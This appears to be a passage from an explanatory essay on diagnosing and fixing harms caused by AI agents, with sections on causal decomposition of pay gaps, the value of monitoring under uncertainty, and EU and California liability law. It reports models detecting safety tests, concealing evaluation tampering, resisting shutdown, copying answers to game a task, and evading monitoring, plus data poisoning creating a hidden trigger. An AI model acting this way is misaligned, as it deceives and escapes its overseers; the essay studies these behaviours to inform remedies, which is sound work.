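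Evaluation awareness is a further problem, because a rerun is a simulation and the model may recognise it as one. In the recreated Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so their 30% rate is an uncertain guide to what they would do on real systems. Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Researchers have seen Gemini models notice that a test was meant to detect a particular bad action and then deliberately take it.

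More realistic simulations solve only part of this problem. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace for coding agents that the institute tested on three Claude models. The models couldn't reliably distinguish real coding sessions from similar tasks in the simulation, but they could still recognise the alignment tests from what those tests asked them to do. Incidents worth investigating usually involve unusual tasks, so this clue is hard to remove.

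The effect of awareness varies between models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that in a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, Kimi K2.6 recognised the scenario and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But in the investor email case, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it voiced suspicion.

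Even with perfect reruns, looking for a humanlike motive may be a mistake. One part of a network could produce an action while another represents disapproval of it, which would make it unclear whether the model "knew" that it was doing wrong. The two-step method avoids some of this difficulty by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain behaviour across many situations. Calling Kimi K2 Thinking lazy in this sense means that it takes more shortcuts when a task needs more work, and implies nothing about how it experiences the work.

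Some behaviour may not depend on such a simple factor. In another test, models found a note admitting that somebody had tampered with an evaluation, and were then asked to report whether they had seen anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% when it came from a whistleblowing employee. Its chain of thought suggested that it did this to be consistent with its earlier self. DeepSeek v3.2 was harder to explain, because the reason for the tampering affected which author it protected most often. Even after testing many combinations of author and reason, the researchers had little confidence that they could predict its behaviour with a new one.

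## Choosing which part to fix

The best part to fix is not always the part that caused the harm. Anthropic attributed its 2026 break-ins partly to biased reasoning in the models, yet cutting the test environments off from the internet would have prevented all of them. The choice depends on how much harm would remain after each possible change, what the change would cost and who could make it. Knowing the cause mainly helps in estimating the remaining harm.

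### How much of a gap would remain

John Jackson and Tyler VanderWeele developed a method for this in public health. In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, they ask how much of a gap between two groups would remain if one factor had the same distribution in both. They used a US survey in which Black men in their early forties earned about a third less per hour than white men. The factors they considered included childhood circumstances, such as family income and the mother's education, and scores on a test of maths and verbal skills, which stood in for what the men had learned at school.

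Childhood circumstances affect test scores, and they also affect pay in other ways. A path analysis would compare the test scores of people with similar childhoods. As a plan for action this is too modest, because it would raise the scores of poor Black children only to those of poor white children, which are already low. Jackson and VanderWeele instead imagine giving Black men the same overall spread of scores as white men while leaving their childhoods as they were:

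remaining gap = G₂ + (d ÷ t) × (G₀ − G₁)

G₀ is the whole gap, G₁ is the gap among people with similar childhoods, and G₂ is the gap among people with similar childhoods and similar test scores. The effect of childhood circumstances on pay is *t*, and *d* is the part of that effect that doesn't pass through test scores. All five numbers come from three regressions. The bracket is the part of the gap that comes from different childhoods, and *d ÷ t* is the share of that part that would remain if scores were equal.

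Suppose one group earns $12 an hour less than another. Its members score 2 points lower on a scale of childhood circumstances, and their test scores are 1 point lower than those of people with similar childhoods. Each childhood point adds 1 point to the test score and directly adds $1 to pay. Each test point adds $3 to pay. Employers also pay the group $1 less than others with the same childhood and test scores.

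- G₀ = 12, G₁ = 1 + 3 = 4 and G₂ = 1
- t = 1 + 3 = 4 and d = 1
- remaining gap = 1 + (1 ÷ 4) × (12 − 4) = $3

Equal test scores would therefore remove $9 of the gap, and equal childhoods would remove $8. Acting on childhood is slightly less effective here, even though it comes first in the chain of causes and is responsible for most of the difference in scores. The two reductions add up to more than $12 because a better childhood works partly by raising scores.

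Jackson and VanderWeele estimated the following for the men in the survey, with their results converted here from logarithms to percentages:

| Factor with the same distribution in both groups | Remaining pay gap |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Childhood circumstances | 26% |
| Years of education | 26% |
| Test scores | 13% |
| Childhood circumstances and test scores | 10% |

The 95% range for the 13% figure runs from nearly 30% to no gap at all, so the survey doesn't firmly establish that test scores are a better target than childhood circumstances. The contrast with years of education still suggests that keeping people in school longer may achieve little if they don't learn more there. A government can't set test scores directly, so it would have to find a policy that raises them. Jackson and VanderWeele suggest making school funding depend less on local property taxes, and think this may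 be more feasible in the short run than equalising childhood circumstances.

The estimate for test scores assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both scores and pay among men of the same race, age and childhood circumstances. Parents' occupations, which the analysis left out, might affect both. Estimating the effect of equalising childhoods requires a similar assumption about childhood and pay. The simple formula also requires effects that are linear and the same in both groups, and it fails if something that race or childhood influences, such as placement in a less demanding class, also affects both scores and pay. More general formulas relax these last requirements. The method changes only the target, so it doesn't require race to be a cause and avoids the dispute over whether anyone can meaningfully change a person's race in a causal diagram.

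### Deciding which differences are acceptable

Measuring a gap between groups first requires deciding which differences between them are acceptable. Jackson later argued that designing the remedy requires the same decision. In his blood-pressure example, a health system wants to reduce a racial gap by changing how often doctors strengthen patients' treatment. Under the plan, doctors would strengthen treatment for Black patients as often as they do for white patients of the same age, sex, blood pressure and diabetes status. The plan ignores insurance because, unlike those characteristics, it has no bearing on which treatment is appropriate.

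For example, suppose the patients are medically alike and doctors strengthen treatment for 60% of those with private insurance and 30% of those without it, whatever their race. If 90% of white patients and 60% of Black patients have private insurance, doctors strengthen treatment for 57% of white patients and 48% of Black patients. A plan that compared Black and white patients with the same insurance would change nothing, because their rates are already equal. A plan that ignored insurance would raise the rate for Black patients to 57%.

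The analyst may still need to know who has insurance, because insurance could affect both treatment and later blood pressure. With Jackson's method, the analyst can use such a variable to estimate a remedy's effect without treating differences in that variable as acceptable.

What counts as acceptable can also depend on the remedy being considered. When doctors decide whom to list for a transplant, they often consider whether a patient has people to help them recover. A study of whether doctors apply their criteria fairly would adjust for this, but a hospital that might provide the help itself should not adjust for it, because doing so would hide the part of the gap it hopes to remove.

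### When an agent's motive is uncertain

For an AI agent, the diagnosis helps predict whether a fix will keep working. A filter on delete commands would stop an agent that deletes monitoring code by mistake, but an agent with the goal of evading monitoring could empty the file instead, or change a setting so the code never runs.

Simple fixes have worked in several cases where the model seems to have been confused or careless. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but used others when that tool was broken. It stopped doing this when the instructions explained what to do if the tool was broken. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make another model better at maths in general, but it often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped doing this when the software made it note after each turn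 whether it was at risk of copying answers.

A company usually has to choose a remedy before it is sure of the motive. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is misaligned. The filter is enough if the agent is confused, but if the agent is misaligned and the company misses it, the company will lose $1 million. Stronger monitoring would prevent that loss and costs $50,000 more than the filter.

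- expected loss with the filter alone = 0.10 × 1,000 = 100
- extra cost of stronger monitoring = 50

The stronger remedy is worth buying, even though the agent is probably just confused. In general, it is worth buying when the chance of misalignment, multiplied by the loss and by the share of the loss that the remedy prevents, exceeds the extra cost. Small changes in the numbers can reverse the answer:

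| Chance of misalignment | Loss if missed | Share prevented | Expected saving | Extra cost | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| 3% | 1,000 | 100% | 30 | 50 | No |
| 3% | 10,000 | 100% | 300 | 50 | Yes |
| 10% | 1,000 | 40% | 40 | 50 | No |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 150 | No |

With the original loss and cost, the break-even chance is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

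On the same figures, the company should pay up to 45 for an investigation that would establish for certain whether the agent was misaligned. It would then buy the stronger remedy only one time in ten, which would cut its average cost from 50 to 5.

Real investigations make errors. Suppose one catches 80% of misaligned agents and wrongly identifies 10% of confused ones as misaligned. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment is 0.02 ÷ 0.83 = 2.4%, so the company can rely on the filter. The average cost of acting on the investigation's results, including the cost of the misaligned agents it misses, is 0.17 × 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 28.5, so the investigation is worth 21.5. But if it catches only half of misaligned agents, a clean result still leaves a 5.8% chance of misalignment. The company should then buy the stronger remedy whatever the result, so the investigation has no value for this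 decision. Some existing tests may be about this weak, such as the one in which Kimi K2 Thinking could choose how broadly reviewers would check its work.

The 10% is the hardest number to defend. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, which is a reason to start with a low number. It also warns that a capable misaligned model would probably act where it had a plausible excuse, and so leave evidence that looks benign. Averages can also mislead. If a loss of 1,000 would bankrupt a company, it should pay more to avoid that loss than this calculation suggests.

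Investigating the cause of a harmful outcome can matter even if, as some people expect, developers keep deploying a profitable model whatever the investigation finds. A developer can still monitor the model more closely, even if that makes the product less useful, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. Even a company that cares only about speed has a reason to act, since a model that sabotages research slows the company down.

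### The case for each part

One argument for fixing the model is that nobody can list all the environments it will be used in. One customer may tell its agents to leave the monitoring code alone, but another may not think to. A repair to the model reaches everyone who uses the new version, and it can carry over to situations nobody planned for. In Anthropic's experiments, a small amount of training on ethical advice cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1% in tests very different from the training. But training also risks changing behaviour nobody meant to touch. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving misaligned answers on other subjects.

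The best reason to fix the environment is that replacing the model doesn't help if the next one would cause the same harm in the same setting. On the sepsis task, a safety lead and a written specification improved the teams of every Claude model tested. Uber's old pay formula would have rewarded any driver for driving fast. Changes to the environment are usually quick and easy to reverse, and a customer can often make them without the developer's help. But they work in only one setting at a time, and instructions also depend on the model following them. Clarifying which instruction took priority ended shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Grok 4 often resisted even when told to allow shutdown with its task unfinished.

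The argument for starting with the data is that errors in it affect both the model and the environment. If a label is wrong, a more accurate model only predicts the wrong thing better, and a hospital that follows the model's scores carefully passes the error on to patients. Changing the health care model's label from cost to chronic conditions raised Black patients' share of the highest-risk group from 14% to 27%. But correcting the data has no effect until somebody retrains the model, and a new label has gaps of its own. Data can also interact. In one case, adding clean lists of numbers to poisoned ones gave a small model a hidden trigger.

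| | Model | Environment | Data or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone who uses the new version | One setting at a time | Every model later trained on the data |
| Cost | Retraining and fresh tests | Often low, but repeated in each setting | Collecting or relabelling data, then retraining |
| Side effects | Changes in unrelated behaviour | Slower or less useful work | New gaps, and interactions with other data |
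| Who can act | The developer | The customer, employer or platform | Whoever keeps the records, with the developer |

Which repair is cheaper often depends on the number of environments. If retraining a model costs $1 million and each customer could make its own environment safe for $5,000, changing the environments costs less in total if there are fewer than 200 customers and more if there are more than 200. The developer pays for retraining and the customers pay to change their environments, so each side may wait for the other to act.

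When a harm is already happening, it makes sense to change the environment first because that is usually fastest. The company can then run other models in a safe copy of the old environment. If they cause the same harm, the change to the environment should stay, whatever happens to the model. If only the original model causes it, and does so in other environments too, the developer needs to repair the model. If models retrained on the same data keep making the same error, correcting the data is the better long-term repair. Changing the environment first is less suitable for an agent that may be working against its users, since the agent could get around the change.

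### Who has to pay when causes are mixed

Liability law affects which side acts first, because a company that has to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* revises the rules on defective products and expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

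Suppose a defective AI system and a hospital's carelessness together cause a patient €100,000 of harm. The patient can claim the full amount from the system's manufacturer, because the directive doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may owe less if the patient was also at fault. If several companies are liable under the directive, such as the maker of a product and the supplier of a defective model inside it, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them. The companies can then argue about their shares under national law, so the patient doesn't have to work out how to divide responsibility for the interaction.

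Several other rules affect which part a manufacturer has reason to fix:

- Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside this one. A developer will find it hard to dismiss a predictable setting as the customer's problem.
- A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't do so if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still under its control.
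- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer itself.

The directive also makes attribution easier for people who can't rerun an incident. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut the presumption, which gives it a reason to keep the records that investigators need.

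These rules leave out many of the harms that researchers try to attribute. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but exclude property used only for work and any data used for work. A company can't claim under them for business files that its agent deletes, and a worker can't claim for unequal pay. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

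The directive takes effect through national laws. Germany passed its law on 8 October 2026, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI liability rules back, while a leading centre-right member says the EU's AI Act is enough.

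California has a narrower rule, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A finding that the harm came from the model therefore doesn't excuse the company that built it or the one that used it.

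The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Air Canada had made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount. It called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI system did. The final text addresses this objection by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

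AB 316 leaves the rest of the plaintiff's burden of proof unchanged and doesn't assign the duty to act to either the developer or the customer. If a Californian sued over harm from the agent in the deadline example, the developer couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could present evidence that the customer had ignored a warning about tight deadlines. The four harm rates would help a court judge how much the deadlines had contributed.
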